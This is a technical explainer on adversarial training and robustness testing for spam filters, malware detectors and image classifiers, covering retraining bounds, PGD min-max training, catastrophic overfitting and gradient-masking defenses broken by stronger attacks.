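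Their proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of T, which is unrealistic for neural networks. The chain above doesn't need this assumption. Poor training raises T(θ̂), which weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The bound does require the defender to deploy the classifier that the oracle attacked in the last round. The 2016 version of RAD retrains once more after the last attacks. With a neural network that starts from random weights, this can produce a different classifier, which the oracle might be able to evade. The 2018 version trains before it attacks and returns the classifier it has just attacked.

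The bound can be loose, because the training loss counts every collected version of a message while a real spammer sends only one. Suppose filter P mislabels three collected versions of a single message, and filter Q mislabels one version of each of two messages. RAD would select Q, which makes two errors to P's three, even though an attacker can get two messages past Q and only one past P.

Giving the attacked versions less weight to correct this breaks the bound. Suppose a message has ten versions that each count one tenth, and the filter mislabels only the current attack. That mistake adds a tenth of an error to the training loss but a whole error to the adversarial risk. Li and Vorobeychik warn that removing old attacks or replacing the original examples with attacked ones also loses the guarantee, as does mixing attacks with gradient steps, the usual way to train neural networks. These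 variants may still work well in practice. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, the best results came from fine-tuning on attacked data alone.

### When real attackers search better than the oracle

The proof requires the training data to include the attack against the final classifier. The oracle's attack is included, but a better attacker may find one that isn't. In the one-feature example, suppose the oracle misses evasions that remove three words. With the threshold at 5, the oracle can only bring the message with 8 words down to 6, which the filter flags. RAD stops after the first round with no training errors, but a spammer who removes three words can still get past the filter.

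*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) reports such a gap. Fifteen gradient attacks, with no limit on the number of changes, had each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time against a hardened Android malware detector. A new attack designed for yes-or-no features succeeded 36.34% of the time when changing fewer than ten features, and 94.56% of the time without a limit.

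Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover attackers who find better solutions than the oracle. It also assumes that the best attack is unique, since an attacker with two equally good attacks might choose the one the oracle didn't return. Both problems disappear if the score is convex, the features are continuous and the cost is strictly convex, like squared distance. The attacker's relaxed problem, which minimizes the score plus the cost, then has one solution that an algorithm can find in polynomial time. But RAD may never stop with continuous features, and although it always stops with yes-or-no features, finding the best attack can then be NP-hard.

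### Adding an allowance for missed attacks

For other classifiers, Li and colleagues use coordinate greedy search with L random restarts as the oracle. They define p_L as the probability that this oracle returns an attack that is not the best one, and they add an allowance δ(p) for such failures to the bound. Here A₀₁ is the adversarial risk with each error counted as 1, for an attacker who always finds the best attack. B is the number of malicious examples, and the training loss T must be at least 1 for every error. With probability at least 1 − p,

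$$\min_\theta A_{01}(\theta) \;\le\; T(\hat\theta) + \delta(p)$$

$$\delta(p) = B\,p_L + \frac{\ln(1/p) + \sqrt{\ln^2(1/p) + 8\,B\,p_L \ln(1/p)}}{2}$$

The first term of δ(p) is the average number of failures. The rest comes from the Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of independent random events is likely to exceed its average. For B independent searches with Bp_L failures on average, the probability of at least t additional failures is no more than

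$$e^{-t^2/(2Bp_L + t)}$$

Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives the fraction in the formula.

Take 1,000 malicious examples, p_L = 0.01 and p = 0.05. The searches fail 10 times on average, and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0. The fraction is then (3.0 + 15.8)/2 = 9.4, so the allowance is about 19 errors, or 1.9% of the malicious examples. The table compares it with the exact number of failures that 1,000 independent searches stay within at least 95% of the time:

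| p_L | Average failures | Allowance δ(0.05) | Exact 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 5.4 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 19.4 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 126.0 | 116 |

The formula gives a limit of 3 errors even for a search that never fails, because this form of the Chernoff bound is loose when failures are rare. A defender who knew p_L could use the exact limit instead. Both columns may also overestimate the number of hidden errors, because they count every search failure as one. If a search misses the best attack but still returns one that evades the filter, the training loss already counts that error.

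### Four weak points in the allowance

The Chernoff bound requires the searches to fail independently, which they do if each search draws its own random starting points. They may not if every search reuses the same starting changes, although the union bound allows this. Suppose the 1,000 messages consist of ten groups of 100 near-copies, and the search either succeeds or fails on a whole group. With a 1% failure rate per group, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one group fails, and each failed group can hide up to 100 errors. The allowance of 19 is then too small almost twice as often as the intended 5%. Markov's inequality doesn't require independence, and it gives a limit of 200 failures at the same confidence.

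The final classifier also depends on the earlier searches, because RAD stops when a search finds nothing new. If every classifier RAD trains leaves exactly one message open to a new attack, and the search finds that attack 99% of the time, RAD stops only when the search misses it. The final classifier then always has a missed attack, even though each search had only a 1% chance of missing one. One missed attack is well within the allowance, but the calculation behind the allowance doesn't account for RAD choosing its final classifier this way.

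The defender can correct for it with a union bound. If RAD runs for at most 20 rounds and each round uses new random starting points, the defender can replace p = 0.05 with 0.05/20. The allowance then rises from 19 to about 24 errors and holds for all 20 classifiers at once, including the one RAD returns.

This correction still assumes that p_L stays at 0.01 or below in every round. Training may raise p_L, as clean logit pairing did when it shrank the regions from which a search reaches an adversarial example. More simply, the defender can attack the finished classifier once more from new random starting points and add the allowance to the errors found, which requires knowing p_L only for that classifier.

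Measuring p_L is the hardest part. With 20 yes-or-no features, a defender can try all roughly one million possible inputs and see how often the search misses the best attack. With 2,000 features, the best attack is usually unknown, so the defender has to compare a short search with a much longer one. If only one in a million starting points leads to the best attack, searches with 10 and 1,000 restarts will almost always return the same inferior attack, and the estimate of p_L will be close to 0 even though the true value is close to 1.

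Li and colleagues report that p_L fell to almost zero after relatively few restarts for several learning methods, with both yes-or-no and continuous features. They conclude that the allowance is small in practice. In the later paper, Li and Vorobeychik add that convergence can be exponentially slow in general, so the result for these models can't be assumed to hold for others.

Finally, both bounds apply only to the training examples. A filter could resist every attack on the spam it was trained on and still let through attacked versions of new spam.

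### From training messages to new ones

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, proved a guarantee for new examples using CycleRobust, a loop much like RAD. It goes through the training examples and queries a perfect attack oracle on each one. Whenever the oracle finds an attack, the learner updates the classifier before moving on to the next example. The loop ends after a full pass without a successful attack.

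Their guarantee assumes that some classifier of the chosen type resists every allowed attack, and it depends on that type's Littlestone dimension. This is the most mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing examples one at a time, provided that some classifier of the type labels all of them correctly. For the one-feature filter with 1,024 possible thresholds, the dimension is 10, because the learner can rule out half of the remaining thresholds after each mistake. If the threshold can be any real number, the dimension is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply.

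Each attack CycleRobust adds counts as a mistake by the learner, so with 1,024 thresholds it adds at most ten, however many messages it trains on. The final classifier therefore depends on very few of the examples, and the rest serve almost as a test set. The number of examples needed for an error rate of ε under attack is proportional to the Littlestone dimension divided by ε, plus a term for the confidence level.

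With an imperfect oracle, Montasser and colleagues prove only that the trained classifier resists future attacks by the same oracle, provided the oracle doesn't change or learn. They note that no formal guarantee was known for ordinary adversarial training, even against new attacks by the method used in training.

A defender who can keep updating the classifier gets a stronger guarantee. If the defender learns of every successful attack and its correct label, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever method the attackers use and however often they change it. With 1,024 possible thresholds, spammers would get through at most ten times. This bound again requires that some threshold stops every allowed attack without flagging legitimate mail.

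### Computing the best filter with an integer program

RAD's training loss overcounts attacks. To find out how much this hurts its results, Li and colleagues compared RAD with the Stackelberg multi-adversary model (SMA), which minimizes the adversarial risk more directly. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the others respond. Here the defender chooses a filter, then each spammer picks the best modification of their own message.

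For linear filters with yes-or-no features, SMA formulates the whole game as a mixed-integer linear program. The filter's weights are continuous variables. For every spammer and every possible attack, a 0-or-1 variable indicates whether the spammer uses that attack, and constraints require each spammer to use its best attack against the current weights. Each message then counts only once, so SMA would choose filter P in the earlier example.

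With 30 features, the full program would need variables for about a billion attacks per spammer. SMA starts with a short list of attacks and computes the best filter against them. It searches for each spammer's best response to this filter, adds it to the list and solves the program again, until the list stops growing. To keep the number of spammers manageable, it groups the malicious messages into 100 clusters and treats the average of each cluster as one spammer. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), which introduced the method, found that 80 to 100 clusters were enough for nearly the best performance.

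On email and web advertising data, SMA had lower error rates under attack than ordinary support vector machines and two earlier game-based methods. It also used more features as the attackers became stronger. A filter with few features is easier to evade, since a spammer can replace a word the filter checks with a synonym it doesn't check.

On Enron emails with 30 features, RAD performed almost as well as SMA, so the overcounting made little difference there. But SMA is an imperfect benchmark because it searches for the spammers' responses with approximate algorithms, and the 2014 paper describes SMA's solutions as only locally optimal. The comparison would not reveal an attack that both methods' searches miss. SMA can handle only dozens of features, while RAD can handle thousands.

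### Larger tests and wrong assumptions

Li and colleagues also tested RAD on Enron emails with 2,000 word frequencies and on MNIST digits with 784 pixels. They trained logistic regression, linear support vector machines and neural networks with three hidden layers. Under attack, the ordinary models did much worse when the attacker's penalty for modifying inputs was small. The accuracy of the retrained models hardly depended on this penalty, and on unattacked data they were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones.

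Part of this stability may come from how the attacker weighs the score against the cost. In the linear filter from the first section, with weights (3, 4) and a score of 10, an attacker whose cost is half the squared L2 length moves 5 units and evades the filter. Dividing the weights and the score by four changes neither the filter's labels nor the distance to the boundary, which is still 2 units. But each unit of movement now lowers the score by only 1.25, so the attacker moves 1.25 units and stops at a score of 0.94, without evading the filter. A training method that produces smaller scores can therefore look more robust against this kind of attacker without being harder to evade. A spammer only cares whether the message gets through, so a test with a fixed budget would be more informative. Li and colleagues include some tests with budgets, in which RAD also improved robustness.

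Li and Vorobeychik also tested RAD when the defender was wrong about the attacker's costs. In one test, the defender assumed that costs grew exponentially with the size of the change, but they grew quadratically. In another, attackers could replace words with equivalent ones at no cost, which the defender hadn't expected. They report that RAD was considerably robust to several errors of this kind. The defender still needs some model of the attacker, though, and these tests didn't vary the quality of the search.

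The experiment with human evaders replaced the computed attacks. *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) describes the email-rewriting study behind it. The 265 participants had 20 attempts per email and earned up to $5 for getting a version close to the original past the filter. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier with 500 words as features, caught 77% of the attempts. The researchers then trained a model to predict which words people would change after each attempt. It was over 97% accurate, and its simulated participants averaged 29.9 points, compared with 26.9 for the real ones.

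Li and colleagues used this model as RAD's oracle and tested the retrained filter on emails that people had written to get past the earlier filter. It caught considerably more of them than an ordinary filter did. But people who received feedback from the retrained filter might have found other ways around it.

### Attacking while the ensemble grows

Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier built attacks into the training of a tree ensemble, a method they call adversarial boosting. Ordinary boosting adds one tree at a time, each trained to correct the current ensemble's remaining errors. Before adding the next tree, adversarial boosting uses the approximate L0 attack to modify every training image to fool the current ensemble as much as possible. It then trains the new tree on both the original and the attacked images, with their correct labels.

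Kantchelian and colleagues applied adversarial boosting to telling handwritten 2s from 6s. The attack could change up to 28 of the 784 pixels, which is too few to turn a 2 into a 6 for a human reader. Over 1,000 rounds, the method generated more than 11 million attacked images from 11,876 training images. Each round discarded the previous attacks, so the training set never exceeded 24,000 images. RAD keeps every attack, and the proof of its bound depends on keeping them. Adversarial boosting has no comparable guarantee, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds whether or not attacks still succeed.

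The hardened ensemble needed slightly deeper trees, with up to six tests in a row instead of four. Its error rate on unattacked images was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary ensemble. Under L0, attackers had to change more pixels to evade it than to evade any other model in the comparison. But under L1, L2 and L∞, it was significantly easier to evade than the ordinary ensemble.

The hardened ensemble's losses under the other norms are more certain than its gain under L0. The exact solver couldn't finish on the hardened ensemble, so the distances measured for it are only upper bounds, while those for the ordinary ensemble are exact. A better attack could only lower the hardened ensemble's distances, which would shrink its gain and increase its losses.

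Training on one attack can also leave a classifier vulnerable to others when the attackers modify real files. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) retrained detectors of malicious PDF files on one such attack. The detectors resisted that attack but were fragile against several others.

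## What happens when min-max training relies on a weak attack?

Retraining a large neural network from scratch after every round of attacks takes too long, so most researchers attack the network while it is still learning. Mądry and colleagues gave the standard formulation, which minimizes the average loss under the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

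Here θ is the network's parameters, δ is the attacker's change to an input x with label y, and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. If this average is close to zero, allowed changes can fool the network on only a tiny share of inputs.

A training step works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of examples.
2. Run PGD on each example against the current parameters.
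3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the attacked inputs, treating those inputs as fixed.
4. Move θ a small distance against this gradient.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and PGD took 7 steps of size 2. They ran PGD only once each time an image came up in a batch, because the image would get a new random start the next time. Unlike RAD, this procedure discards its attacks after each training step, so RAD's upper bound doesn't apply to it.

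### Why the gradient at the attacked input can be enough

Treating the attacked inputs as fixed looks like a mistake, because the best attack changes whenever θ does. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows when it is safe. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed δ. If g has a continuous gradient in θ and a single change δ\* attains the maximum, then

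$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The best attack does shift when θ changes slightly, but near a maximum this shift has almost no effect on the loss.

PGD usually finds only a local maximum, so its result may not be δ\*. Mądry and colleagues respond that the theorem still holds if the attacker is restricted to a region where the local maximum is the highest point. The training step then lowers the worst loss in that region, but the loss may rise elsewhere. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD training, but says the training works well in practice against the kind of change it uses. A more general version of the theorem covers the kinks in ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps, but it too needs at least one exact maximizer. *Optimization and Optimizers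 for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a weak attack can even give a zero gradient, which stops the training.

Mądry and colleagues' evidence that PGD's local maxima are good enough is the restart experiment mentioned earlier. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow cluster without outliers, even though the maxima were about as far apart as random points within the budget.

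As they acknowledged, this doesn't show that the cluster contains the best attack. For the earlier classifier made of 392 copies of the two-feature pair, the total scores of many PGD runs would also cluster, around an average of about −1,384 with a standard deviation of 51. The lowest possible score, −1,960, is far outside that cluster.

### When the attack misses the worst change

A small example shows what happens to training when the attack misses the maximum loss. Suppose a classifier has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and the attacker can change an image in only one of two ways. Change A gives a loss of θ₁ + 3θ₂, and change B gives θ₁ − 3θ₂. (Adding a constant to both would keep the losses positive without changing the gradients.) Training starts at θ = (0, 0), where both losses are 0.

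If the attack finds only A, the gradient is (1, 3), and a step of size t against it leads to (−t, −3t). The loss under A falls by 10t, but the loss under B rises by 8t. The training log shows progress while the worst case gets worse. What happens next depends on whether the attack notices B:

| | Parameters | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
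| After a step against A | (−t, −3t) | −10t | 8t | 8t |
| Then another step against A | (−2t, −6t) | −20t | 16t | 16t |
| Or instead a step against B | (−2t, 0) | −2t | −2t | −2t |

Training with an attack that always misses B raises the worst loss by 8t at every step. An exact attack switches to B after the first step, and the second step then lowers the worst loss by more than the first step raised it.

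### When two attacks are equally good

Even with an exact attack, the first step in this example raised the worst loss. A and B are tied at (0, 0), which violates the condition that only one change attains the maximum. With ties, Danskin's theorem gives only the slope of φ in each direction h, which is the largest value of h·∇g among the tied changes.

Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any exact maximizer lowers φ, unless that gradient is zero. They proved that φ rises in the direction of the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for smooth functions but not at a kink. In the example, φ has a slope of 10 in the direction (1, 3) and a slope of 8 in the direction (−1, −3), so it rises in both directions.

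Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found this error and gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Slides by Cevher, a member of that team, titled *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, use the loss xδ with δ between −1 and 1. Its maximum over δ is |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so no step from there could reduce it. In the two-loss example, a better step exists because lowering θ₁ alone reduces both losses.

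Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method that finds such steps. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi takes several attacks on an example and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. Here, equal weights give a combined gradient of (1, 0), and a step of size t in the opposite direction lowers both losses by t. But DDi can combine only the attacks it has, so it doesn't help if the search never finds B.

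Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties can have the same effect because training steps aren't infinitely small. If the loss under B starts lower by c, the step against A still raises the worst loss whenever 8t is greater than c. The narrow clusters in Mądry and colleagues' experiment suggest that near-ties are common. On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training gave better results on networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this.

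Exact attacks don't guarantee convergence either. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a game in which attacker and defender take turns choosing their best response to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

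### How accurate the attack has to be

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured how far an attack is from a local maximum. For an L∞ budget ε, their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

$$c(x') = \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x L(x') \rVert_1 - (x' - x) \cdot \nabla_x L(x')$$

It treats the loss as linear around the attacked input x' and computes how much more the attacker could raise the loss by moving elsewhere within the budget. A value of 0 means that no such move would raise the loss under this linear approximation.

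For the two-feature classifier with score 3 − 4x₁ − x₂ + 5x₁x₂ and a budget of 1, we can use the negative score as the loss. FOSC is then 5 at the starting point (0, 0), 4 at (1, 0), and 0 at the best attack, (1, −1). But it is also 0 at (−1, 1), the corner where PGD gets stuck without evading the classifier. FOSC can therefore show that a search stopped too early, but not that it converged to a weaker attack than the best one.

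Wang and colleagues proved a bound on training with attacks whose FOSC is at most δ (here a number, not a change to the input). After T steps with a suitable step size, the average squared length of the true gradient of the worst-case loss is at most

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

The first term comes from training on random batches. In it, σ measures the noise in their gradients, Δ is how far the loss starts above its minimum, and L describes how quickly gradients change. Quadrupling the number of training steps halves this term. The second term comes from the attack's inaccuracy and doesn't shrink with more training, so it sets a floor proportional to δ.

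The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input within the budget, meaning that it curves downward in every direction with curvature of at least μ. The loss then has only one maximum around each input, which rules out both ties and bad local maxima. The bound therefore covers an attack that stops before reaching the maximum, but not one that gets stuck at a bad local maximum.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, training with 40 PGD steps instead of 10 made little difference. Each step was a sixth of the budget, so 12 steps in one direction could cross the whole allowed range. Using FGSM, a weaker attack, instead of PGD for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training data) made the final network more robust.

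Wang and colleagues then stopped each PGD run once its FOSC fell below a limit, and lowered this limit during training. A wide network trained this way kept 48.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. When the attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss instead of cross-entropy, the difference was only half a point, so part of the gain was specific to the cross-entropy attack.

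### Catastrophic overfitting

Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training on 10-step attacks takes about 11 times as many passes as ordinary training. Training on FGSM takes twice as many.

Mądry and colleagues also trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM attacks. It correctly classified 95.1% of images attacked with FGSM, but 0.0% of those attacked with PGD. It classified only 90.3% of unmodified images correctly, so FGSM had made the images easier to classify. Researchers call this label leaking, because FGSM computes its changes from the correct label and the network can learn to recognize the resulting pattern.

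The two-feature classifier shows how a network can do well in FGSM training without being robust. FGSM moves the input from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the score is again 3, so training on this attack does not penalize the network for the adversarial example at (1, −1).

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made FGSM training work by starting each attack at a random point within the budget. They coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a failure others had run into, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training images. Starting from the unmodified image, taking too large a step, training for longer and using some learning-rate schedules all made it more likely. To catch it, they ran PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stopped when accuracy collapsed.

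Random starts are only a partial solution. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that networks still collapse with larger perturbation budgets. In one comparison, FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, while training on 10-step PGD reached 50.48%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested why random starts help, and credited the smaller size of the resulting changes. Their experiments showed that diversity among the attacks, which Wong and colleagues had suggested as the reason, wasn't crucial. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget ε. If the attack starts at a random point, takes a step of ε and cuts off anything beyond the budget, the root-mean-square change is only about 0.82ε. Smaller changes help because FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which is more accurate over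 shorter distances. GradAlign, the remedy Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, penalizes the network when its gradients at nearby points differ, which keeps the loss closer to linear.

Random starts delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to about epoch 70 in CIFAR-10 tests in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). The collapse can also be reversed. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes FGSM training without random starts that switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust.

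### Newer explanations and a way to reset the weights

Recent papers explain the collapse in terms of what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern in its training data. This explanation fits the collapsed network's higher accuracy on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones.

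In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on FGSM attacks and saved its weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of the weights. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout.

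Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Because the training loss barely changed, minimizing it did little to push the weights back toward the robust region. In the two-loss example, moving θ by (3t, −t) likewise leaves the loss under A unchanged but raises the loss under B by 6t, so training on A alone does nothing to prevent that move.

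Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan tested this with a single-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

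The reset has to come early. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.9%. Resets can't rescue plain FGSM training, because its average eventually drifts away too.

The check also requires a strong enough attack. During the collapse, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD broke the network. In another run, even 10-step PGD on the held-out images failed to reveal a collapse that appeared on the test set.

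### Different losses for attacker and trainer

A strong search can also fail because it optimizes the wrong objective. In min-max training, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the trainer minimizes, usually cross-entropy, which makes training a zero-sum game. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the two sides need different losses.

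With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Lowering cross-entropy helps the trainer because the error can't exceed it, but an attacker may raise cross-entropy while the error stays at 0.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two changes to an input. After the first, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. After the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51. Only the second change causes an error, but its cross-entropy is 0.71, compared with 2.21 for the first. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the first and misses the adversarial example, even with a perfect search.

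Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximize the margin instead, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score. A positive margin always means an error, so the attack with the largest margin succeeds whenever any attack can. The trainer still minimizes cross-entropy at the attacked input. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin.

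On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, but so did an existing attack that also targets each wrong class. Training on BETA barely changed the best robustness reached. It mainly helped by avoiding robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robustness on new images late in training. For networks trained on 10-step PGD, accuracy under the same attack fell from 46.7% at the best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training. For networks trained on 10-step BETA, it fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%.

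The margin corrects the attacker's objective, but the search is still approximate, so BETA can get stuck at a local maximum. Like any attack that targets every wrong class, it is also slow when there are many classes.

### What a stronger attack buys

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods using the same network designs and training settings. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

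| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random starts | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

(LIET and NuAT are single-step methods with extra safeguards against collapse. Plain FGSM avoids 0% because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD.)

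Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, though, these methods surpass it only when PGD training doesn't use weight averaging, which is part of the benchmark's settings for every method. With averaging, PGD training is 0.4 points more robust than NuAT and takes 2.4 times as long.

That small advantage has disappeared on harder datasets. Pan's method with resets, which takes about half as long as PGD training, reached 27.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 26.9% and 19.8% for PGD with weight averaging. The two were level on CIFAR-10.

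Training against a stronger attack also requires a larger network. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD attacks learned to give every image the same label, although networks of the same size became accurate with ordinary training.

PGD training is more dependable than many of the methods that need less compute. Under AutoAttack, NuAT's accuracy falls to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, about half that of PGD with weight averaging. ELLE, a single-step method that encourages the loss to stay close to linear, averaged 32.5% over three runs on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. The same networks averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD, so testing with that attack alone would not have revealed most of the failure.

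## Why do defenses that resist one attack fall to a stronger one?

The ELLE networks that withstood 50-step PGD but not AutoAttack are one recent case among many. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses against adversarial examples don't work. Most of these defenses had passed their designers' own tests.

A test can overstate robustness because the attack's search fails to find adversarial examples that exist within the attacker's limits. It can also do so because the attack doesn't account for part of the defense, such as a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Or the test can assume the wrong kind of attacker, for example one who edits a list of features when real attackers have to produce working files.

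### Gradients that lead nowhere

A gradient attack uses the classifier's gradient to find an adversarial example. Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to the attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Suppose the linear filter with weights (3, 4) rounds each feature to one decimal place before it computes the score. The score then changes in small jumps and is flat between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its starting point. But a message with a score of 10 is still about 2 units from the boundary.

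The attacker can get around this by rounding when computing the score but not when computing the slopes. The slopes are then (3, 4) again and lead straight to the boundary. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this method as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They re-tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented, without proof, as robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

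Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This has the same effect as rounding, and BPDA defeats it by computing the slopes from a smooth version of the encoding.

Randomness can also mask gradients. One defense resizes and pads every image at random before classifying it, so a step that helps the attack under one random choice may not help under the next. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these choices and called an attack on all of them "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over new random choices at every step, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Their attack succeeded on every image, even though they counted a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label ten times out of ten.

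PixelDefend uses a generative model trained on natural images to replace the input with a similar but more probable image, which is meant to remove the adversarial change. This masks gradients because the replacement takes a long chain of computations, and gradients tend to vanish when propagated back through so many steps. But the output closely resembles the input, so an attacker using BPDA can compute gradients as if the procedure left the input unchanged.

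| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding keeps about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The encoding's designers had trained with their own attack, which was too weak to make the network robust to stronger ones.

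### Signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list several patterns that a tester should expect, and results that break them are suspicious. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Success should rise as the attacker is allowed to change the image more, and it should reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker can then replace the image with a picture of something else.

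In the thermometer results, attacks computed on a different network and then tried on the defended one lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' attack on the defended network itself lowered it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can also use these transferred attacks, so the designers' attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

A search can fail without showing any of these signs. Networks trained with logit pairing have usable gradients, but most searches on them end at poor local optima. After catastrophic overfitting, a 10-step attack beats a one-step attack, as it should, and a tester who tries only one-step attacks sees nothing wrong.

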